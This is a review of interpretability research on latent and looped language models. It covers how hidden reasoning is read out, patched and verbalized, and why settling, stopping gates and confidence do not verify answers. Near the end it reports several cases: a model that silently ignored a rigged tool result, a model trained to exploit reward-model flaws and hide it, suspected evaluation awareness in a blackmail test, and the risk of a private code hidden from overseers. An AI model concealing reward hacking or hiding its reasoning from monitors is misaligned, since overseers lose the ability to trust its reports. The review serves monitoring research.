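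Dilgren and Wiegreffe call a solution "verified" if it passes this test. The test rules out many coincidences, because a readout of 30 unrelated to the crosswords would be unlikely to change to 60. But it changes only the question, and finding out whether the model uses the 30 requires changing the hidden state itself.

### Where CODI computes steps and where it takes a shortcut

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, did this for a small three-layer CODI model. Their task resembles the repeated multiplication described earlier for looped models. Given 3, 4 and 7, the task is to multiply the first two numbers and add 1 to get 13, then multiply by 7 and add 1 to get 92, and keep the remainder after division by 50, which is 42. A step-by-step solution would need the intermediate result 13.

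The logit lens showed the intermediate result at all six latent tokens, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, and a probe detected it with near certainty. The probe couldn't find the last input at any latent token, but that input appeared at the marker that closes latent mode, and attention at the answer position went directly back to the input.

Liang and Pan then used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose the model answers 42 when given 3, 4, 7 and 13 when given 3, 5, 7. A researcher copies the hidden state at one position in the first run to the same position in the second and lets the second run continue. If its answer becomes 42, that state contains the information from the 4 that the model needed, in a form the rest of the model uses.

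When the second number was changed, patching the marker that opens latent mode restored the right answer every time if the patch was applied after the second layer. Patching the first latent token worked about 80% of the time, and patching the second worked about 70% of the time in the earlier layers. Patching later latent tokens never worked, although the logit lens showed the same intermediate result there. The answer apparently depended on the early copies of that result.

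When the last number was changed, patching the latent tokens never helped, but patching the answer position could restore the right answer every time. The model therefore computed the first step in or just before its latent tokens and combined it with the last number only just before answering. Liang and Pan call this late fusion. No latent token contains 13 × 7 + 1, which a written solution would show as a step.

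With three multiplications, CODI still formed both intermediate results. With four or more, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable, even in problems with 31 multiplications. Giving the model up to 20 latent tokens didn't reliably produce more steps.

The missing steps may reflect the shortcut described earlier, in which a multiplication gives the same result for different running values. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 have this effect because they share a factor with 50, so a model can often do well by tracking a rough summary and the last few numbers. No multiplier has this effect when the divisor is a prime number instead of 50. CODI's accuracy fell below 9% for all three primes tested, and the readable intermediate result disappeared. A model that wrote out its steps still got every answer right with the prime 41, and CODI reached 91% with 48, which allows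 many shortcuts.

### Removing, swapping and erasing latent tokens

The most ambitious claim about Coconut is that its latent tokens hold several reasoning paths at once and eliminate the bad ones, as in a breadth-first search. Hao and colleagues concluded this from logic puzzles about made-up categories, in which the model has to find a chain of links from one category to another. They interrupted Coconut after one or two latent tokens and had it write the next step. After one token, its probabilities were spread over several categories, with "lempus" highest at 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch.

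Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether Coconut and CODI need latent tokens on such puzzles by ending latent mode early. The models almost always gave the same answer with no latent tokens, whereas comparable models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps. They also trained models to answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent tokens, so that all three modes had the same training. On the logic puzzles, answering immediately was as accurate as using Coconut's latent tokens and within 0.4 percentage points of using CODI's. The latent-token models' advantage over ordinary models therefore evidently came from the training. The models might still search in the latent tokens or while reading the question, but their answers don't depend on a search in the latent tokens.

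An experiment in the original Coconut paper supports the same conclusion. Hao and colleagues replaced the latent tokens with identical filler tokens and kept the training schedule. Accuracy hardly changed on their harder set of logic puzzles (from 97.0% to 96.6%), but it fell from 34.1% to 24.1% on GSM8K. The model does seem to use the contents of the latent tokens for arithmetic. According to the workshop version of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's paper, the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI needed more than half of their latent tokens, on average, before their answers to GSM8K problems stopped changing.

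In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried a more direct test with larger models. They gave each model the reasoning it had produced for a different question and let it continue as if it had produced that reasoning for the current question. They did this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, once with written reasoning and once with Coconut's latent tokens.

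| Model | Accuracy after swapping written steps | Accuracy after swapping latent tokens | Answers changed (written / latent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 52.8% / 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73.1% / 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62.3% / 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 74.9% / 23.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent tokens are closer to placeholders than to reasoning. That seems right for these models on this test, although the tokens did change some answers. But the researchers had trained the models on the kind of logic puzzles for which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found latent tokens unnecessary, and many MMLU questions depend more on knowledge than on a chain of steps. The models may never have learned to use latent tokens for such questions. The result doesn't contradict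 the evidence that Coconut uses latent tokens for arithmetic.

Models that reason about pictures are similarly insensitive to changes in their latent tokens. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that setting every latent token in a model called Monet to the same value barely affected its performance. In a second model, Mirage, even replacing the tokens with random noise made little difference. Setting the tokens close to zero in one version of Mirage caused the only large drop in performance and made the model repeat itself.

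In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one latent token at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI. On GSM8K, this changed roughly 10% to 20% of the answers, or more, in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Some answers may have changed because the model never normally receives a zero as input, not because it lost an intermediate result. Still, the difference between the two tests fits the other evidence that arithmetic depends more on latent tokens. A low percentage doesn't show that a token is useless, since the other five may contain the same information.

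Li and colleagues also measured how erasing one step affected the model's predictions at each later step. In written reasoning, the largest effect was usually on the next step. In Coconut and CODI, the effect often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went from an early token directly to the last. Printing the latent tokens in order would therefore suggest the wrong connections between them, even if each token had a clear meaning.

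The point at which a model appears to settle on an answer can also depend on the readout. Li and colleagues took yes-or-no questions that the model answered both ways across repeated runs, and estimated its support for each answer after every latent token. When they scored the answers in the model's usual answer format, one was already well ahead at the first token. When they placed the same hidden state in a separate prompt and read out the next word, both answers kept substantial support until the last step. A transcript could therefore show either an early decision or continuing doubt, depending on which readout it was based on.

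### What training on written steps can and can't provide

Liang and Pan found direct evidence that learning to write steps shapes the hidden steps. When they removed the teacher-student comparison from CODI's training, the last intermediate results remained readable. When they also stopped training the network to write solutions, those results were no longer readable. The teacher and student share all their weights, so the network may reuse some of what it learned for writing "13" when it produces latent tokens.

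Fan and colleagues found a similar effect in LOTUS. After the last loop, the most likely token at a position matched the written solution 70.9% of the time. When they trained the same design only on final answers, the match rate was 9.4%, yet the model still solved 63.3% of the problems, slightly more than CODI with SIM-CoT. This model may have taken recognizable steps despite the low match rate, since its training didn't tie particular steps to particular positions. But a looped model can evidently do well on these problems without states that people can easily read. Training on the steps without the answer also gave a poor match (9.1%), so step targets alone weren't sufficient.

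Training a model on written solutions can also leave its reasoning unreadable. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, by Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), describes a looped model for writing code that learns to predict a whole chain of thought compressed into 64 vectors. None of these vectors has to correspond to a word or a step. The model scored 63.6% on average across four coding tests, compared with 63.2% for written reasoning and 62.7% for training on answers alone. These differences are too small to reveal much about how much reasoning the vectors do, but the results show that a developer could train on written reasoning, match its accuracy and have no readable steps to inspect.

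Conversely, hidden states sometimes contain readable steps even when the model was not trained on written ones. Liang and Pan trained an ordinary three-layer transformer on answers alone and could decode every intermediate result, each at the position of the next input, but they could not do so in a five-layer version. A modest change to the design can remove the readable states, so developers would have to test each model they train.

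These findings apply only partly to Ouro and Huginn. Coconut and CODI were trained on short solutions to a narrow set of problems, and their hidden states fill positions where words would otherwise go. Ouro and Huginn learned to loop while predicting general text, without targets for individual steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that standard readouts may fail on models that learn hidden reasoning during such general training.

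LOTUS is the closest link between the two groups, because it loops and its hidden states are often readable. But it places the steps of a solution at different positions, so after the final loop "9 + 8 = 17" is in one block and "17 * 2 = 34" is in another. Its six loops improve all the blocks together, so no single loop corresponds to a step of the solution. The loops are still necessary, since accuracy fell from 70.0% to 22.7% when Fan and colleagues stopped the trained model after one loop.

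## Why settling, stopping and confidence do not verify an answer

People can measure how a hidden state behaves even when they can't read it. From loop to loop, the state may change less and less, the model's predicted answer may stay the same, and its confidence in that answer may rise, until a learned component ends the looping. All of this can happen when the answer is wrong, so it doesn't show that the model has checked its work.

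### What a check has to do

Verifying an answer requires a check that would expose an error. For (9 + 8) * 2, a calculator is enough. It gives 34 regardless of the model's answer, so 36 would fail. For a mathematical proof, a program such as Lean checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Neither check depends on the model's confidence.

Checking an answer does not check the reasoning behind it. If a model works out (9 + 8) * 2 by writing "9 + 8 = 16, and 16 * 2 = 34", a calculator confirms the 34 even though both steps are wrong. Lean would reject those steps, but it checks only what the model wrote down. When Lean accepts a looped model's proof, the proof is correct however the model found it, but the computation in the loops remains unchecked. To verify that computation, someone would have to express the hidden steps in a form that a program could test, then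 show that the model had used them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's test of latent tokens expresses the steps in a testable form but does not show that the model used them.

### Settling on the wrong answer

Suppose a model's state is a single number, x, and each loop replaces it with 0.5x + 3. Starting from 0, the state becomes 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625, and it settles towards 6. Each loop halves its distance from 6, because a state of 6 − d becomes 0.5(6 − d) + 3 = 6 − d/2.

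Suppose the question was "What number times 3 is 21?" The right answer is 7, but the state still settles at 6. A model with the rule 0.5x + 3.5 would settle at 7, and in both models each change is exactly half the one before. Someone who watched only how quickly the changes shrank could not tell the right model from the wrong one. Multiplying the answer by 3 would expose the error, since 6 × 3 is 18. The test for settling misses it because that test uses only the model's own states and never checks them against the question.

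Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found the same failure in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles. It applies the same layers repeatedly to a hidden state, as looped language models do, though it isn't a language model itself. It solved 55% of a set of extremely hard puzzles. In some of its failures, the state settled at a fixed point that gave a wrong grid, and further loops didn't change it. In other cases, the network stayed near a wrong grid for many loops, then jumped to the right one.

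A Sudoku answer can also be checked against the rules. Ren and Liu count the surplus copies of each digit in every row, column and box, so a row with three 5s adds 2 to the total. The total is zero only if the grid obeys the rules, and a grid that breaks them has a total above zero even if it is stable. The network can overwrite digits that the puzzle supplied, so a grid with no conflicts might solve a different puzzle. Someone therefore also has to compare the grid with the original clues.

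The conflict count may help explain why the network gets stuck. In one puzzle Ren and Liu examined, the count rose slightly before falling to zero as they moved the state from the false fixed point toward the true one. They do not conclude that the network is minimizing the number of conflicts.

Right answers can also fail to settle. When Ren and Liu gave the network very easy puzzles, such as a grid with one row missing, it remained stable only about 75% of the time. It sometimes found the right grid in the first two passes and then changed it to a wrong one. Adding easier puzzles to the training data fixed this. Combining that change with a majority vote across relabeled versions of each puzzle and several saved versions of the network raised accuracy on the hard set to 96.9%. The vote is better evidence than a single run, but it still measures only agreement among closely related runs.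 Counting the conflicts in each grid and checking it against the clues could catch the remaining wrong grids without a vote.

### What settles in looped language models

In looped language models, the hidden state can settle for almost every token, so settling does not help identify wrong predictions. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* compares eight looped models from four families. It counts a token as settled if the last changes to its hidden state are less than a quarter the size of the first ones. In the three models that receive the prompt again in every loop (Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo), 98% to 100% of tokens settled. If 98% of tokens settle and 20% of predictions are wrong, at least nine in ten wrong predictions come from settled states.

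Among the models that receive the prompt only once, 93% to 96% of tokens settled in Ouro-2.6B, but only 10% to 19% did in the smaller Ouro-1.4B.

A model's prediction can also settle while its hidden state is still changing. For each token of an answer, the researchers found the first loop after which the most likely token never changed. In six of the eight models, including all four versions of Ouro, 76% to 89% of tokens had settled after the first loop. Ouro-1.4B's predictions therefore usually settled after one loop, although its hidden state kept changing. Huginn was the only model whose predictions settled gradually. Only 33% of its tokens had settled after one loop, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops.

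In the six models that decided early, 73% to 88% of the total change in the predicted probabilities came after the winning token was fixed. That token's lead over the second choice kept growing, so much of the gain in confidence came after that point. Lam-Muir found a related pattern in the small model trained on invented facts. Once the right answer ranked first, it rarely dropped, while the hidden state kept growing in a direction that the output layer ignores.

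Settling varied little with difficulty in competition mathematics, although harder problems might be expected to take longer to settle if settling reflected careful work. Between the easiest and hardest of five levels, the number of leading-token changes differed by less than 0.08 per token, and the share of tokens that settled differed by less than 3 percentage points. Huginn was a partial exception on arithmetic, where its leading token changed an average of 1.3 times for one-digit numbers and 1.7 times for three-digit numbers.

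The researchers also measured accuracy after each loop, but only for predicting the next token of the prompt, where they knew the right answer, so the results don't show whether the model can solve the question. The base Ouro models were most accurate at loop 3 or 4, which matches the four loops they were trained with. When the researchers ran six loops, the accuracy of Ouro-1.4B fell from 60.5% to 58.0%.

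The reasoning-tuned versions of Ouro predicted the wording of questions best after one or two loops on most of the datasets, and then got worse. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version, the later loops changed 7.0% of the first loop's predictions from wrong to right and 9.1% from right to wrong. The models' confidence on this test also became a worse guide to their accuracy, as the average gap between the two grew from 13 or 14 percentage points after the first loop to between 18 and 21 after the last. These models may still solve problems better with more loops, since their tuning taught them to write solutions, not to predict the wording of questions.

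### Agreeing with the final loop

An answer that is the same after 24 loops as after 32 has stopped changing, but it may still be wrong. Luo and Yu (2026) measured stability and correctness separately in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*. They gave Huginn 128 multiple-choice questions from ARC, a test of school science, and 128 from MMLU. After each loop, they recorded which answer letter had the highest probability and compared it with the correct answer and with Huginn's answer after loop 32.

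| Test | Loop | Correct at this loop | Same answer as loop 32 | Same answer, and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 4 | 31 | 27 | 23 |
| ARC | 16 | 28 | 99 | 81 |
| ARC | 24 | 27 | 117 | 93 |
| MMLU | 4 | 27 | 67 | 47 |
| MMLU | 16 | 46 | 108 | 68 |
| MMLU | 24 | 45 | 120 | 77 |

On ARC, the number of questions where the intermediate answer matched the final answer rose from 27 to 117, while the number of correct answers fell slightly. By loop 24 Huginn had nearly stopped changing its answers, but its accuracy was no better than guessing.

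Luo and Yu also derive a condition that guarantees an intermediate answer will match the final one. Suppose option A leads its closest rival by 2 points. If the remaining loops change the difference between any two options' scores by less than 2, A will still be ahead. In every run that met this condition, the intermediate answer matched the final one, as the proof requires. Checking the condition requires the final scores, so a model can't use it to decide when to stop. Even if it could, a guarantee that an answer won't change doesn't make the answer correct.

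Huginn can also settle on two different answers to the same question. On 32 ARC questions and 32 MMLU questions, Luo and Yu compared two ways of obtaining its answer. One used the answer letter, and the other left the options out of the prompt and scored the full text of each one. The two methods ended on the same answer for only 10 of the ARC questions and 12 of the MMLU questions. At loops 8, 16 and 24, full-text answers differed from the final answer 6% to 7% of the time, compared with 34% to 36% for letters. Full-text answers were also correct more often, but the samples were too small to establish that difference. Because the prompts differed too, the scoring method may not account for all of these differences. Still, a claim that a looped model has settled on an answer is incomplete without the method used to obtain that answer.

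### What a stopping gate learns

Ouro's exit gate determines when the model has looped enough, but it doesn't check the answer. According to *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026), Ouro's developers froze the rest of the model in the final stage of training and measured how much each extra loop improved the prediction of the next token. They used those measurements to train the gate to estimate whether another loop was worthwhile.

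A model might give the right word a probability of 99% after both loop 2 and loop 3 for one token, and 5% after both loops for another. The extra loop helps neither, so the easy token and the hopeless one can have the same training target, and the gate learns to stop in both cases.

The gate's results on real questions fit this. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, the gate in Ouro-1.4B stopped the model after 2.8 loops on average, and 58% of the answers were wrong. When the model ran all four loops, 57% were wrong. The gate was designed to save computation, and it did so with little loss of accuracy.

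Popescu and colleagues then replaced the gate with simple rules, such as stopping when the top answer's probability passes a threshold or when the hidden state barely changes. They tested two sizes of Ouro on six benchmarks and used separate data to choose the best rule for each of the 12 combinations. The simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five and used fewer loops in seven, though many of the differences in accuracy were small. The gate therefore appears to detect little about an answer that a confidence threshold would miss. It was also slow to act in the comparison of eight models, where Ouro ran for six loops and its gate stopped 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the answer token had settled.

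Confidence was far more useful in small models that Popescu and colleagues trained on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. The models' predictions stayed uncertain for more loops when expressions had more operations. In the best version, stopping as soon as the model was confident gave 99% accuracy after about 1.5 of the six available loops. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that harder mathematics barely changed the dynamics of larger models. Each arithmetic expression has a single answer to compute, whereas a written solution to a hard problem still contains many ordinary words that are easy to predict.

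But even on this task, stopping early did not mean the answer was right when Popescu and colleagues trained the gate together with the model. One such gate stopped after 1.59 loops on average and kept almost all of the model's accuracy, but the model was only 76% accurate with all six loops, so about a quarter of the answers the gate released were wrong.

### Extra loops can correct an answer or spoil it

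Extra loops often raise accuracy. On the MMLU questions above, Huginn answered 27 correctly at loop 4 and 44 at loop 32, a gain of 13 percentage points that it had already reached by loop 16. In the comparison of eight models, its accuracy at predicting prompt tokens rose from 45.4% to 62.0% and didn't fall again. Ouro-1.4B also improved on word problems with more loops.

These gains are good evidence that the later loops do useful computation, but the individual answers don't support the further claim that the model reviews its first answer and corrects it. Between loops 4 and 32, Huginn changed 24 of the MMLU answers from wrong to right, 7 from right to wrong, and 30 from one wrong answer to another. After these changes, 84 of the 128 answers were still wrong. Someone who saw only that an answer had changed couldn't tell which kind of change it was without the answer key, which Luo and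 Yu had.

In *Think-at-Hard*, Fu, You and colleagues (2025) found a similar mix of corrections and new errors in single-token predictions. They converted Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary language model, to a two-loop version of Ouro's design, then tested its predictions on written solutions to reasoning problems. The second loop corrected 8.7% of all predictions and changed 2.1% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 73.1% to 79.7%.

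Fu and colleagues then ran the second loop only where the first prediction was wrong, which raised accuracy to 81.8%. On competition mathematics problems, the model solved 47.9% under the same policy, compared with 40.6% when it always looped twice. The policy works because something outside the model checks whether the first prediction was right. The competition problems had no correct next token to compare with, so Fu and colleagues used a larger model's predictions, and some of the gain may have come from that model's knowledge.

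A model in normal use has no such help. Fu and colleagues therefore trained a small network to imitate the policy from the model's hidden states. For the smallest model, the network made the same choice as the policy about 83% of the time. Using it still improved average performance over nine benchmarks, so it is useful to predict where the model is likely to be wrong. But the network also makes mistakes, and the user can't see which of its decisions are wrong.

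### When settling does predict a right answer

Settling is an excellent guide to correctness under some training methods but not others. Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Reasoning Models*, trained small networks to solve Sudoku by repeatedly revising a whole grid. They first used a standard method, in which the network learns to improve on predictions from a single earlier pass. The network solved an average of 32.6% of the hard puzzles this way. With more passes, its predictions changed less and less, but it became more confident in wrong grids and gave the right solution a lower probability.

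They then trained the network on predictions from many of its own passes, the kind of input it receives in use, and it solved 99.2% of the puzzles. They used AUROC to measure how well settling predicted correctness. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer looks more settled than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.50 with the first training method, which is no better than chance, and 1.00 with the second.

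The two networks had the same architecture, and Helbling and colleagues measured settling the same way in both. They could tell which kind of network had produced a settled state only from the known solutions, not from the state itself. The link between settling and correctness could also fail on puzzles unlike those in the test, much as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model was stable on hard puzzles but not on easy ones. Helbling and colleagues describe settling as a sign of success, "not a formal certificate of correctness". Nobody needs to rely on it for Sudoku, because conflicts are easy to count. It would be more useful for questions whose answers have no easy check, but there it is also harder to find out whether the sign can be trusted.

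Huginn's hidden states contain evidence about correctness too. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) ran the model repeatedly on the same problems from different random starting states. Runs that led to right answers tended to end closer together than runs that led to wrong ones. They then trained a classifier to predict from the sequence of hidden states whether the answer would be right. Its AUROC was close to 1.0 on simple word problems and around 0.8 on programming tasks.

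A developer could use such a classifier to choose among several runs or to send doubtful answers to a person. But its scores may partly reflect which problems are easy for Huginn, since the test included different problems as well as different runs. An AUROC of 0.8 also means that a wrong run outranks a right one about a fifth of the time. Du and colleagues labeled a sequence of hidden states as correct whenever its final answer was correct. If Huginn guessed the right answer or reached it by a faulty route, the classifier was trained to treat those runs as correct reasoning.

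## Turning hidden states into a transcript

There are often several ways to reach a right answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) shows what different models print for the same word problem. John writes 20 pages a day, so how many days will he take to write three 400-page books? A model trained to write its reasoning prints "3*400=1200" and "1200/20=60" before the answer, 60. A latent-token model such as CODI prints only the answer.

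The problem can also be solved one book at a time. John needs 400/20 = 20 days for each book, so he needs 3 × 20 = 60 days for all three. The printed answer of 60 is consistent with both methods, and it would also be consistent with a shortcut that no person would write down. Someone who fills in the missing steps to make the output easier to follow may describe a method the model never used. The sentences would be fluent and the arithmetic correct, so a reader couldn't detect the mistake from the text.

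### Four kinds of transcript

Four quite different things can fill the gap, and they can look alike on the page.

| Kind of transcript | Who or what produces it | What ties it to the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Invented illustration | A writer imagines what each loop might do | Nothing |
| Word list | A readout such as the logit lens scores the vocabulary | A fixed calculation on the state, which misses whatever the readout ignores |
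| Verbalizer's text | A trained model receives the state and writes about it | The state is an input, but the verbalizer's own knowledge also shapes the text |
| The model's later account | The model answers a question about its earlier work | The model can draw on stored results from earlier positions, but may simply solve the problem again |

An invented caption for Ouro's four loops might read, "Loop 1: identify the problem. Loop 2: find the total number of pages. Loop 3: divide by 20. Loop 4: check the answer." The caption would be the same whatever Ouro's hidden states contained. Loops can in theory reproduce written steps, but in the comparison of eight looped models, Ouro's leading answer token had usually stopped changing after the first loop. The last line of the caption is the most misleading because it implies that the model verified its answer.

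Published explanations can be more careful than this. Apolo's *Thinking in Silence*, a company blog article, describes Ouro's prediction after each loop as a "draft" of the next token and compares looping to Newton's method, which improves a numerical estimate step by step. Both comparisons suit Ouro because its training rewards a good prediction after every loop. The article also explains that the intermediate states exist only as vectors, and it doesn't present any loop as a sentence.

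Apolo's phrase "private scratchpad" is harder to justify, since a scratchpad holds notes that someone wrote to use later. Apolo also warns that monitoring "completely loses its meaning if the model's reasoning isn't expressed in text". That worry is fair for the hidden computation, but Ouro also writes some reasoning as text, which a monitor could still read. The same article describes a training method that shortened Ouro's written solutions, which helped it finish hard problems within limits of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens.

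A word list is at least a measurement, so it can give some evidence of how the model reached its answer. If the logit lens showed "1200" and then "60" for John's books, that would be some evidence that the model had totaled the pages first. A list showing "20" and then "60" would be much weaker evidence that it had found the days per book first, because 20 is also the number of pages per day given in the question. Changing John's speed to 25 pages a day removes the coincidence. The answer is then 48, and the intermediate result would be 1200 if the model totaled the pages first or 16 if it found the days per book first.

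Researchers are still improving word lists. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a hidden state will affect later layers. The earlier lens averages that effect over many text positions, and those that give poor readouts add noise. The new version groups similar hidden states, fits a separate matrix to each group, and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It then filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate values that a model used more reliably than the earlier lens did. If a published list has been filtered this way, readers need to know what the filter removes, or they may think the hidden state was tidier than it was.

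### A decoder that learns to write the missing steps

A word list for John's problem would probably contain numbers without the operations that connect them. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a latent-token model, such as Coconut or CODI, together with a decoder that writes whole equations. The model has to give the right answer after its latent tokens, and the decoder has to write the k-th step of a worked solution from the k-th latent token. For John's books, the decoder should write "3*400=1200" from the first latent token and "1200/20=60" from the second.

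The decoder has the same architecture as the model itself. It receives one latent token, z, and writes the step one text token at a time. If the tokens of the correct step are y₁, y₂ and so on, the training loss for that step is

−Σ log p(yₜ | z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The loss is small when the decoder gives each correct token a high probability. Training adjusts the model as well as the decoder, so it changes what the latent tokens contain. With GPT-2 as the base model, this training raised Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.6% to 44.8%. In ordinary use the model runs without the decoder and prints only its answer, but a researcher can put the decoder back to inspect the latent tokens. Wei and colleagues say the decoded steps can be used for "verification or error diagnosis".

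A good reconstruction may come largely from the decoder, because the loss has it predict each token with the earlier tokens of the same step already given. Once the decoder has "3*400=", it can compute 1200 even if the latent token doesn't contain that number. The equals sign follows from the format of the training data, so the latent token only has to supply the 3, the 400 and some indication that they should be multiplied.

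The decoder isn't given the question, so it can't copy the 3 and the 400 from it. But the model computed the latent token from the question, and hidden states can retain traces of the input that the model isn't using, as Merin found with digits in Ouro. The second step is harder to explain this way, because it starts with 1200, which isn't in the question. The second latent token must contain either 1200 or something the decoder can derive it from. It might contain the answer and John's speed, since 60 × 20 is also 1200.

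The training data also favors particular routes. The worked solutions, reduced to bare equations, came from a set of 385,000 examples that GPT-4 helped generate. If solutions to problems like John's usually total the pages first, the decoder learns to write that route. The model may learn to follow it too, since the same training shapes its latent tokens. But the decoded text would look the same if the model took the other route and the decoder filled in the usual one.

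Ferreira and colleagues found that the decoder could fail completely outside arithmetic. They trained a SIM-CoT model on questions about everyday knowledge, with short written explanations as the steps. The model answered about 64% of the questions correctly, but its decoder produced the same uninformative pattern, beginning with "People", for every latent token. On word problems, the text was more varied and often contained numbers from the right calculation, but it was also noisy and repetitive. The failure on everyday questions is easy to notice, but if the decoder had learned to write a different plausible explanation each time, its output would have been much more convincing and just as uninformative.

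Some of the evidence for step-by-step training comes from the word lists. When Wei and colleagues gave Coconut five latent tokens without the decoder, its accuracy fell as low as 12.5%, and the word lists showed numbers but almost no operators such as + and −. They concluded that the latent tokens had lost the operations, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely saw operators even in models that worked well, so a lack of operators in a word list doesn't establish that the model has lost the operations. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that something had gone wrong.

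### Scoring a description by rebuilding the state

SIM-CoT needs a written solution for every training problem, but in most uses of a language model nobody knows the right description of a hidden state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) instead scores a description on whether a second model can rebuild the hidden state (also called an activation) from it. The paper calls this tool a natural language autoencoder.

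The tool consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which one token's embedding has been swapped for the hidden state. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original list of numbers.

Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt state is close to the original, and it adjusts the reconstructor to rebuild the state more accurately from the descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

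The researchers score the reconstruction by comparing its error with the error from always guessing the average state. If guessing the average leaves a squared error of 100 and the reconstruction leaves 30, the score is 1 − 30/100 = 0.7. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions capture a good deal about the state but also omit a good deal.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a hidden state from that layer as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages of text and summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the corresponding hidden states. This stage alone gave a reconstruction score of 0.3 to 0.4. But Claude wrote the summaries without seeing any hidden states, so the verbalizer was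 initially trained on one model's guesses about another, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

The two models could also develop a private code, in which the words carry information that the reconstructor can use but people can't read. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only a little each time, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. But a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee this. In early experiments without the preparatory stage, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their scores improved.

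### What the descriptions get right and wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on facts they could establish independently, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. The descriptions became more informative as training went on across three Claude models, though some gains were small. The tool for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

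The descriptions also contained many false statements about the text the model was reading, and further training didn't make these less common. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage didn't mention. This error was typical in getting the general subject right and a detail wrong. Statements were more often true when they were about themes rather than details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Deleting a true statement usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true.

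These checks work only for statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. Nobody can check directly whether the model was "planning a joke about a rabbit", so the error rate for statements about its thinking is unknown. The researchers suggest treating the descriptions as a source of hypotheses and testing the important ones by other means.

In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 before using the tool, and had then relied on its own answer. The researchers also used a separate method, which estimates how much different internal features contribute to an output. They found that features for a number ending in 91 were already active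 while the model was still reading the problem, and that this early answer influenced the final one more than the tool's result did. This hidden calculation resembles the missing steps in John's problem, and two quite different methods gave evidence of it.

The absence of a thought from a description is weak evidence that the hidden state lacks it. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. When the researchers described 50 random tokens from each response, the descriptions mentioned this suspicion less often than the responses did. Descriptions left it out even for tokens right next to the written suspicion.

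A verbalizer's weights can also hold information that the hidden state doesn't contain. In one experiment, AI agents had to discover why a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Researchers had taught the model about supposed flaws in the systems that score AI answers, then trained it to exploit them and conceal that it was doing so. Agents with access to the verbalizer could find the cause without seeing the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights also contained information about the flaws. This may not matter to an auditor looking for leads, but it matters a great deal for a transcript, because the verbalizer might draw on its own weights to describe a familiar situation, whether or not the hidden state contained that information at the time.

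Activation oracles, a related kind of tool, answer questions about a hidden state, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train them on states paired with questions and known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes in wording raised or lowered their oracles' scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did, made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. A question gives an oracle something to build a plausible answer around. The verbalizer receives no question, so an unexpected topic in its output is somewhat better evidence that the topic was in the state.

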